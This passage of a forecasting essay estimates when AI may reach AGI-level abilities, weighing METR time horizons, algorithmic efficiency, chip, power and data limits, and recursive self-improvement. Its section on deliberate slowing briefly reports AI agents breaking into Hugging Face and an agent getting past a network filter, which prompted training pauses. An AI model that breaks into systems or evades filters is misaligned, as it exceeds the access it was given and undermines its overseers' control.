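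Even if progress depends on new ideas, the extrapolation requires fairly few. 80,000 Hours estimates that a new driver of progress appears every one or two years, so one or two would appear in the 23 months before the trend reaches tasks that take a person a working month. The methods that produced the trend so far were all refinements of the recipe, so the trend is evidence against the view that longer software tasks require new foundations. It provides no evidence about abilities that METR's tasks do not need, such as remembering for months what one learned on the job.

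### Test scores and real work

METR's agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a summary of METR's research, reports that software maintainers rejected half of the AI-written code changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a popular coding benchmark. METR's November update also includes tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

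GDPval, which OpenAI published in 2025, covers more of the economy. Professionals in 44 occupations supply tasks based on their own work, and other professionals compare a model's result with a person's without knowing which is which. At launch the best model matched or beat the person almost half the time, and in December 2025 OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.2 did so about 70 per cent of the time. But each task comes with a complete brief, so GDPval doesn't test finding out what a client wants, which is often much of the job.

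OpenAI has since published figures on work that its researchers needed done. *Research acceleration*, its November 2026 report, estimated how often coding agents completed research tasks on their own.

| Human time needed | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's curve to these four numbers, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths, gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling time of about five months, not much longer than on METR's own tasks. The 80 per cent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80 per cent estimates are fragile because they extend the curve far below the shortest tasks in the table, but Naam reaches a similar conclusion from more detailed data. He estimates an 80 per cent horizon of 16 minutes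 at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and about 9 minutes at Google. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

The agents' uneven abilities can explain why the two horizons moved apart. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Making a task shorter doesn't help much if the agent is bad at that kind of work. If agents always fail at a quarter of a company's tasks, whatever their length, their overall success rate can't reach 80 per cent, even if they can complete weeks-long tasks among the other three quarters.

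OpenAI's numbers could also understate the improvement. As the Russian report notes, OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate as the models got better. If they now delegate harder work, a constant success rate would mean the models had improved.

Naam calculates that estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times longer than OpenAI's real 80 per cent horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. Some of this gap comes from measuring different people's working times. METR's testers were new to each task, and by Naam's account an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster, which would reduce the gap to a factor of three or four. If the whole factor of 33 is real and stays constant, it adds five doublings to the forecast. An AI that reliably does a month of real research work would then arrive around the end of 2029 at four months per doubling, or in autumn 2032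 at seven. If the gap keeps widening, as Naam believes it will, both dates are too early.

### Weak ability and slow adoption

Slow adoption is a poor explanation for the failures at OpenAI. In October, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. When OpenAI asked staff what they would trade to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30 per cent of their team's compute.

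In other workplaces, the two causes are harder to separate. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching increase in downloads. Weak ability could produce this pattern if much of the extra code is bad. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that even at OpenAI, work that looks finished can need substantial correction.

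But the pattern could also arise if all the code were excellent. Suppose coding makes up 36 per cent of the work on a release and becomes 2.8 times faster, while design, review and testing take as long as before. The time per release then falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8 = 0.77 of what it was, and releases rise by 30 per cent. People may still do the remaining 64 per cent because agents cannot, which is a limit of ability, or because the company has not yet let agents try, which is a limit of adoption. Downloads also depend on whether anyone wanted more software. In September, in an earlier *Research acceleration* (2026) report, OpenAI similarly said that overall progress at its own laboratory would probably not keep up with its measures of activity.

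A company could distinguish failures caused by slow adoption from those caused by weak ability by giving agents every document and permission that its employees have. Any failures that remained would be due to weak ability. OpenAI probably comes closer to this than any other company that publishes figures. In October, its agents still failed to complete 54 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks on their own, down from 77 per cent in March.

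## How much past progress came from scale and how much from ideas

AI systems improved both because developers used more computing power and because they learned to use it better. Forecasters need to separate the two, since one may slow down before the other. Economists have long had the same problem with national output, and they estimate how much growth the extra workers and machines can explain, then credit the rest to better technology. AI researchers similarly choose a level of performance, estimate how much training compute a developer needed to reach it in different years, and call the decline "algorithmic progress".

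### Effective compute

Suppose that each year a company trains with four times as much compute, and better methods cut the compute needed for any given performance to a third. Its new model is then as good as one trained with last year's methods on 4 × 3 = 12 times last year's compute. Researchers call compute multiplied by the gain from better methods "effective compute". After two years it has grown 144-fold, with compute contributing a factor of 16 and better methods a factor of 9.

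The two factors multiply, so each one's share of the progress is proportional to its logarithm. Compute's share is log 4 / log 12, or 56 per cent, and better methods account for the other 44. This split depends on how fast efficiency improved, which nobody has measured well. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, compute's share would be only 38 per cent.

An early study, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Hernandez and Brown, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the network behind the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition, fell 44-fold by 2019. It also cites a 2013 study by Katja Grace, which found that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 per cent as much to progress as better hardware in fields such as chess and physics simulation.

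### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

The usual estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a scaling law with an added term for time to over 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard bodies of text. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, falling almost threefold a year and 22,000-fold over the whole period. The compute used grew by more than that, about seven orders of magnitude, so it contributed more than better methods did.

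Later estimates are higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put models on a single scale, much as the Epoch Capabilities Index does, then examined how much compute it took to reach each level. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), covers only models from 2023 to 2025. For each capability level, it draws a line through successive models that each reached that level with less compute than any before.

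| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64×, with updated data |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× by the main method, 10× or 20× by two others | 2× to 50× for the main method |
| MIRI | 16× from the median line, 60× from a weighted average | 2× to 200×, around an overall guess of 20× |

These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 2024 figure covers pretraining, while MIRI's also includes later stages such as reinforcement learning. MIRI also measured catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. A company catching up can train on the leader's answers and tune its model to existing tests, but this doesn't help anyone reach a new level. Reasoning models also shift some compute from training to use, and the comparison doesn't include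 that compute.

The data are also thin, because companies often keep their training compute secret and most tests stay informative for only a few years. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by a contributor to several of these estimates, shows how extrapolating from two models can give an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

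Statistical models tend to assume, falsely, that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could make the estimated rate of improvement in methods as much as nine times slower.

The essay's best guess is that efficiency improves about tenfold a year when all stages of training are included, with an 80 per cent interval of twofold to fiftyfold. But the essay argues that this rate is hard to reconcile with what developers changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold a year implies a millionfold gain, and their designs don't look different enough to explain that. One explanation Epoch AI considers is better data, and the other is methods whose benefit grows with scale.

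### Better text or better networks

Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic" is a misleading word for progress that compute doesn't explain, because much of it comes from better training data. Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained small models with combinations of publicly known training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, then compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy tests.

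With a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, moving from 2019 text to 2025 text was equivalent to using 12 times the compute, and moving from the GPT-2 recipe to that of OLMo 2, an open model, was equivalent to using 3.7 times. Making both changes was equivalent to only about 15 times the compute, or 1.57 times a year, although the separate gains multiply to 44. Combining the reported gains of individual inventions can therefore overstate their total effect.

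Frontier models may not benefit from data in the same proportion as small ones. The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users recommended, while the 2025 one came from a much larger crawl, filtered by a program that predicts which pages improve a model. Small models have little capacity to spare for bad text, and large ones may do better with more text of lower average quality. Patel and Han also point out that many changes to networks were valuable because they kept very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that an experiment with small models cannot measure.

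### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by measuring how much individual changes contributed. They started with a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. They tested activation functions (the formula each unit applies to its input), normalisation (rescaling numbers inside the network), ways of marking word order, learning-rate schedules and optimisers. Most of these changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested improvements together, including the move to the transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate reductions.

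They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the usual networks for language before the transformer, at a range of sizes. For both, the reducible loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. If C is the transformer's compute, the LSTM needs more by a factor proportional to

C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39,

so every tenfold increase in C multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a better one. By contrast, a transformer with four of its parts returned to older versions had an exponent of 0.089, so the changes to those parts saved roughly the same factor at every size.

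Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023.

| Change | Saving in compute | Share of total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and text, from Hoffmann and colleagues | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The 2024 estimate is still 6.5 times as large as the total. They suggest that better data, better tokenizers and many small inventions could explain the gap, as could a slight error in the exponents.

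That last possibility is serious, because the models had at most 29 million parameters and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. When the researchers changed the gap between the exponents by 25 per cent in either direction, while keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. LSTMs might also scale better if people tuned them as carefully as they have tuned transformers. The factor of 3.7 relies on the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues first printed, and the corrected constants give about 2.4. None of this changes the ranking, since the move to the transformer remains by far the largest item.

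Some gains are hard to credit to either ideas or scale. Suppose a new architecture saves a factor of 10 on a small budget and 1,000 on a large one. The extra factor of 100 requires both the invention and the money, and no accounting rule can divide it between them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore rejects the usual formula, in which capability equals efficiency times compute. It describes an extreme alternative in which better algorithms bring no further gain until developers have enough compute to exploit them.

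A steady yearly rate can even appear when nobody is inventing anything. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains the same design on a growing budget each year. The design is a mixture of experts, a transformer that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Measured against an LSTM, its efficiency grows by about 63 per cent a year. Measured against an ordinary transformer, it is twice as efficient every year and never improves. (The fixed factor of two is itself doubtful. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found larger savings, of 7-fold and 20-fold, which also grew with compute.)

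Forecasters who multiply a trend in compute by a separate trend in efficiency may therefore count some of the same growth twice. Using the first version of the Gundlach figures, Forethought estimates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Nearly all of the progress at that fixed size also came from the transformer.

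It is less clear whether researchers need large budgets to find such methods. Epoch AI's guest essay *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the essay replied that researchers first developed the three largest advances the essay names at tiny scale. Both can be right, since a method can look mildly promising in a small experiment but need a large one to confirm its value.

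### Small models that beat large ones

The computer scientist Sara Hooker thinks people give scale too much credit. Her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* argues that the link between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5 per cent of its parameters. Her earlier paper *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) plots two years of entries to a public leaderboard and shows more and more large models scoring below the best model with under 13 billion parameters. She attributes much of the progress to techniques that add little training compute, such as training on examples of instructions and letting a model look things up.

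Her examples show that a model's size is a poor guide to its quality, but size is not the same as training compute. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 3.5 trillion for Falcon 180B. At six operations per parameter per token, the smaller model used about a fifth of the larger one's compute, although it had less than a twentieth of the parameters. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* explains that small models are cheaper to run, so a company with many users can save money by training a smaller model on more text than the scaling laws recommend. Training compute can then keep growing while models stay the same size or shrink.

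A small model may also get part of its ability from a large one, through distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the performance of the larger model it learned from and took about 3 per cent as much compute to train. That is a thirtyfold gain in efficiency only if we leave out the compute used to train the larger model. Better data can also depend on compute that such calculations leave out. Meta used Llama 2 to help build the filters that chose Llama 3's training text, and many developers now train on text that larger models wrote.

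Hooker could answer that a company trains the teacher model once and can then produce many cheap student models, which saves money for everyone who uses them. But imitating an existing model mostly spreads abilities the field already has, and the dispute about AGI concerns abilities it does not have yet. Her case is stronger where the best models improved without much more training compute, as Epoch AI says they did in the year before its essay. Even there, part of the gain came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and developers have since scaled both up enormously.

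### One large advance and many refinements

On this evidence, the transformer accounts for most of the efficiency gained in pretraining between 2012 and 2023, and all the other ideas were refinements. The most valuable refinement corrected a mistake about how to divide a compute budget between model size and training text. Reinforcement learning for reasoning came later and falls outside the calculation. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that early reasoning models gained about as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times more pretraining compute.

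Even the transformer counts as a refinement if more compute could have achieved the same result. By the Gundlach figures, an LSTM would need about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP (3,360 × 1.3 × 10²²) to match the loss of a typical notable transformer of 2023, and the largest training runs now exceed that. In practice nobody would have trained such an LSTM, because it must read text one token at a time and cannot make full use of thousands of chips. Nobody knows whether an LSTM with the same loss would have the same abilities.

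This kind of accounting would also miss a new foundation. It measures each idea by how much more compute the older method would need to reach the same level. If the older method levels off before that point, the saving may be undefined, as Gundlach and colleagues note. The estimates therefore leave out any ability that the older methods could not have reached with any amount of compute.

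## How long the inputs can keep growing

Developers have increased the training compute of frontier language models about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. To keep up this rate, they need more money, chips, electricity, data and researchers every year, and these will not all run short at the same time.

Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimates the largest training run that each physical limit would allow by 2030. It counts chips in units of Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip at the time. For comparison, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

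| Limit | Likely supply by 2030 | Largest training run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electricity across many American sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Unavoidable delays in the calculation | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

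The delays arise because the steps of a training run must happen in order. A network's layers compute one after another, and each parameter update builds on the last, so adding chips eventually stops making a run faster.

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030, and that electricity would run short first, followed by chips. Epoch AI's later study *AI in 2030* also found continued growth feasible. It lists three things that could break the trend: a change in investor sentiment or regulation, a shortage of chips or energy, and AI that automates much of AI research.

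### Money

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

Revenue has kept up so far. 80,000 Hours puts frontier AI's yearly revenue at about $100 billion and says its growth has sped up, from threefold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and 5.5-fold so far in 2026. Four more years of threefold growth would bring revenue to about $8 trillion, enough to pay for clusters that cost trillions. But it could not triple many more times after that, because roughly one further tripling, around 2031, would take it past the world's total white-collar wages, which make up about a quarter of world output.

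Financing could become a problem well before then. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Once it does, they must draw on savings, borrow or sell shares, so the build-out depends more on investors' confidence. In mid-October the cost of insuring against defaults by American technology companies reached a record, according to Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026).

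Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors will fund a moderate expansion and see what it earns before deciding on the next one, rather than commit a trillion dollars at once. The wait for those earnings grows with the size of the project.

| Investment in compute | What the company has to wait for | Typical wait |
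|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Delivery of its own chips | 6 months |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year. On the essay's estimate, a company that would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030 on the old trend would get it around 2035.

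This slowdown had not appeared by late 2026. The essay's starting figure was 2.2-fold annual growth in OpenAI's compute spending in mid-2025, and Epoch AI's newer figure is threefold. Some builders have also shortened the waits. For example, xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. The essay also says the effect could be half as large as its main estimate.

### Chips and the machines that print them

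The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant.

Training compute grew faster than the supply of chips partly because developers devoted a larger share of their chips to training. They can also take a larger share of the world's chips, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together already used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025, so their combined share can grow at most about fourfold. If their needs grow fivefold a year and the supply grows 2.5-fold, they would need all the world's AI compute in about two years.

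AI companies have been taking factory capacity from makers of phones and personal computers. 80,000 Hours says AI chips already take up about half of the most advanced capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading AI chips. Once AI chip production doubles again, it can grow only as fast as TSMC builds and equips new factories.

Those factories need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print the finest patterns on a silicon wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Dylan Patel, head of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, worked out in a March 2026 interview how many machines AI needs. Enough of Nvidia's Rubin chips to fill a one-gigawatt data centre take about 55,000 wafers of the most advanced kind, and each wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times. That makes 1.1 million passes, and memory and other chips bring the total to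 about 2 million. A machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 per cent of the time, so it makes

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 ≈ 590,000 passes a year.

Making one gigawatt of AI chips a year therefore takes about three and a half machines. Patel expected about 700 machines to be in use by 2030, enough for 200 GW of AI chips a year if they made nothing else.

80,000 Hours uses this to forecast slower growth. If ASML's output lets world chip production grow by only 20 per cent a year from 2029, and chips improve by 30 per cent a year, compute grows by a factor of 1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56, or roughly 50 per cent a year. Compute has recently been growing three- to fivefold a year.

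Patel expected ASML to make slightly more than 100 EUV machines a year by the end of the decade, but ASML has since raised its plans. It now aims for about 85 in 2027 (Jacob, 2026, *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years*) and 110 in 2028, with perhaps a dozen more. It still expects to fall short of demand in both years.

These plans barely change the result. If chipmakers had 275 machines at the start of 2026, the middle of Patel's range, ASML's planned deliveries would bring the total to about 535 at the end of 2028. If deliveries then stay at 120 a year, the number in use grows by 22 per cent in 2029 and 18 per cent in 2030, close to the assumed 20. If deliveries instead keep rising by 30 per cent a year, the number in use grows by about 27 per cent a year, and compute by 65 per cent instead of 56.

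The other assumptions matter more. ASML is making its machines faster and upgrading those that customers already own. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) describes strong demand for these upgrades. Patel left such gains out of his calculation for simplicity, although EUV machines have more than doubled in capability since the early models.

The 30 per cent for better chips may also be too low. 80,000 Hours attributes a further 30 per cent a year of past growth to adapting chips to AI work, for instance by calculating with fewer digits. If that continued, compute would double every year (1.2 × 1.3 × 1.3 ≈ 2). But Nvidia has already moved from 16-bit numbers to designs optimised for 4-bit and 6-bit ones, which leaves few bits to cut. Other improvements don't show up in a count of operations. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run agents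 grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

The 20 per cent refers to yearly production, and developers keep the chips they already have. If production grows 2.5-fold a year until 2028 and 1.5-fold a year after that, the total stock still grows by 90 per cent in 2029, 71 per cent in 2030 and 62 per cent in 2031, ignoring chips that wear out.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* predicts a similar slowdown, with the world's AI computing capacity, measured in gigawatts, growing by only 25 per cent in 2031, compared with 2.2-fold a year today. With chips doing about 28 per cent more work per watt each year, total compute would grow by about 60 per cent that year. The agreement is weak confirmation, because the forecast draws on Patel's estimate and on earlier work by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose projections 80,000 Hours also cites.

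Older factories could help only a little. Dwarkesh Patel, who conducted the interview, suggested making AI chips with the previous generation of equipment, which doesn't need EUV. Dylan Patel replied that a model runs on many chips at once and loses time whenever data passes between them. Smaller transistors let each chip do more of the work, so less data has to move between chips. On some tasks, Nvidia's Blackwell chips are about 20 times as fast as its older Hopper chips, a far larger gap than the difference in their raw arithmetic speed.

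Customers have a strong incentive to pay ASML to expand, because the EUV machines needed to make the chips for a one-gigawatt data centre cost about $1.2 billion, while the finished data centre costs $50 billion. ASML's chief executive says that its suppliers, including the optics maker Zeiss, are not limiting its expansion, and the first phase of a new campus should open in 2029. Growth of 50 to 100 per cent a year is therefore a reasonable forecast for 2029 to 2031, but by 2035 ASML will have had time to build many more machines, if chipmakers order them. A war over Taiwan would be far worse than a shortage of machines, because it could destroy most of TSMC's factories. In February 2025 the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 25 per cent chance of an invasion before 2030.

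### The next hundredfold

If compute grows by a factor g each year, the next hundredfold increase takes log 100 / log g years. This is 4.2 years if compute triples each year and 11.4 years if it grows 1.5-fold. The realistic cases lie between these two figures, since the slowdown would start only around 2029.

| Growth in compute | Hundredfold increase over end of 2026 | Total increase by end of 2035 |
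|---|---|---|
| Threefold throughout | Early 2031 | 20,000 times |
| Threefold to the end of 2028, then twofold | Mid-2032 | 1,150 times |
| Threefold to the end of 2028, then 1.5-fold | End of 2034 | 150 times |

Counting the chips developers already have would bring the last date forward by a little over a year. The slowdown matters more after 2029 than before, so it hardly affects the earlier dates implied by METR's time horizons. But it makes a large difference to anyone who expects AGI to need thousands of times today's compute.

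80,000 Hours estimates that the amount of progress that used to take two years would take three to five once growth in compute slows, and five to seven if the research workforce also stops growing quickly. Genewein and colleagues calculate that even with no further growth in spending, better hardware and software would cut the cost of a fixed task at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion in compute now would cost about $250,000 in six years.

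### Electricity

Power needs grow more slowly than compute. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and about 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute, but in a 2024 study Epoch AI expected that by 2030 chips would be four times as efficient, lower-precision number formats would halve the power needed, and runs would last three times as long. Together these changes reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 27 × 5,000/24 megawatts, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

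One of the largest sites today, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, has a power capacity of about 1.1 GW and cost $35 billion. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Developers could also spread one training run over several sites, according to the 2024 study.

Patel now thinks electricity is easier to obtain than chips. Amazon has built data centres in as little as eight months, whereas a chip factory takes two to three years. Electricity is also a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times the usual price. They can also add gas or solar plants within three to five years.

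National electricity demand is a more serious concern. According to 80,000 Hours, AI chips will use at least 4 per cent of American electricity by 2028 if sales stay at their present level, and a further tenfold increase by 2030 would take 40 per cent. Europe 2031 forecasts about 370 GW of AI capacity worldwide in 2031, with just under 70 per cent of it in the United States. At full load, that American share would draw about 250 GW, more than half of the average output of the country's power stations in 2023. If utilities cannot build that much in five years, or local opposition stops them, there will not be enough power to run many of the chips in these forecasts, and electricity will be the tighter limit.

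### Data

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of distinct text, which should grow by half by 2030. At 1.3 tokens per word, that is about 650 trillion tokens today and 975 trillion in 2030. Images, video and audio might triple the total.

Suppose developers follow Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Since C = 6ND and N = D/20, a compute budget of C calls for

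D = √(C/0.3) tokens.

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 820 trillion tokens, or most of the text on the indexed web in 2030, including spam. Filtering would greatly reduce the supply, though developers can repeat good text a few times with little loss. On these assumptions, text becomes scarce for pretraining runs of this size around 2030, at about the same time as chips and power. The amount of text needed grows only with the square root of compute, so a run with 100 times the compute needs ten times the text.

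80,000 Hours thinks that training models on their own solutions, once these have been checked, "largely solves" the data shortage. Agents can produce similar data by working in simulated environments, such as a copy of an online shop where a program can verify the purchase. Building better environments has been a major source of recent progress.

This works when results can be checked quickly. If a task, such as a hiring decision or a research programme, takes a year to show whether it went well, a developer who starts in 2027 will see at most nine rounds of results by the end of 2035, however many chips it owns. It could run thousands of these projects in parallel, but only by putting AI to work in thousands of real organisations. Synthetic data therefore relieves the shortage of text much more than the shortage of data on slow, messy work, which was already scarce on the internet.

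### Researchers, human and artificial

New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so steady progress takes a growing workforce. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025. Two more tenfold increases at that pace would bring it to 300,000 by about 2033. 80,000 Hours expects growth in the number of researchers to slow in the early 2030s, unless AI can do their work.

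The companies say this has begun, but most of the figures are their own. In September 2026 Anthropic reported in its R&D Automation Index that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. OpenAI said the same month that it had an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, though people still choose the research priorities.

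Employees of AI companies give higher estimates than outsiders of how much AI helps with coding. In Anthropic's staff surveys, the reported speed-up in coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI has made coders at such companies about twice as productive, and that the trend would lead to a 20-fold gain in 2028 if it continued.

As with software releases, faster coding speeds up only part of the work. If coding is half of a research project, doing it 20 times faster makes the whole project only 1.9 times as fast. For a larger speedup, AI would have to take over the other half, which includes deciding what to try and judging what the results mean.

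Kirgis and colleagues tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. This suggests that research judgement lags behind engineering, though two cases with a model that is no longer the newest prove little about 2028. The same gap appeared at METR, where staff found that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful.

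Whether AI research can feed on itself depends on how much each gain helps with the next. In the simplest model, an improvement of one unit speeds up research enough to bring a further improvement of k units, which brings k², and so on. The total is

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) if k is below 1.

If each gain in AI leads to a further gain k times as large, a k of 0.5 eventually doubles the original gain, and then progress from the loop stops. With k at 1 or more, the gains keep adding up without limit until something else stops them. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If that means k is now 0.1 to 0.2, self-improvement currently adds only 11 to 25 per cent to the progress made by people and chips. Naam says he could be wrong and that better data are needed.

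In the opposite case, each doubling of AI's ability might take half as long as the one before. If the first took a year, the second would take six months and the third three months, and infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth and expect frictions to slow it long before then, though nobody knows at what point the frictions would start. 80,000 Hours thinks a feedback loop could produce three to five years of progress in less than one.

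Compute is the most obvious constraint on artificial researchers, because they need chips for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and colleagues, describes an extreme case in which better algorithms improve results only with more compute. If that is even partly true, a million artificial researchers would spend much of their time waiting for chips, and the lithography limit would slow them too. But if small experiments reveal most good ideas, the artificial researchers could make up for slow chip production.

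How much AI can contribute also depends on how easily an idea can be tested. An AI can test a more efficient architecture by training a small model and measuring its loss, so it can search through thousands of variants much as it searches for proofs. Refinements of current methods suit this kind of search well. A way for systems to keep learning over months of work is slower to test, and researchers don't agree on how to score it. AI may therefore supply refinements for years before it supplies a fundamentally new approach, although its recent record in mathematics makes it risky to assume that it can't supply one.

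### Deliberate slowing

Developers can also choose to pause training. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. In September an agent got past a network filter, and OpenAI said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

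Pauses of this length hardly affect a forecast for 2035. A pause in training delays progress by at most about its own length, and often by less, because new chips keep arriving. If compute grows threefold a year, a developer that stops for six months resumes with 1.7 times as much. Anthropic's spending on compute was still growing fourfold a year in the quarter when these pauses took place, and in October ASML's customers were asking to order machines for 2029 and 2030.

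A coordinated slowdown could matter much more, especially if it limited the building of data centres. In September, Dario Amodei called for the industry to coordinate its pace, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The White House accord that six companies signed that month is voluntary and covers internal controls and outside auditors.

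*AI 2040: Plan A*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, recommends, but does not predict, a binding agreement between the United States and China. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise the scenario, the two countries agree to a verified ban on runaway self-improvement, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 rather than within a few years. The scenario shows that politics could delay superintelligence by more than any shortage of chips.

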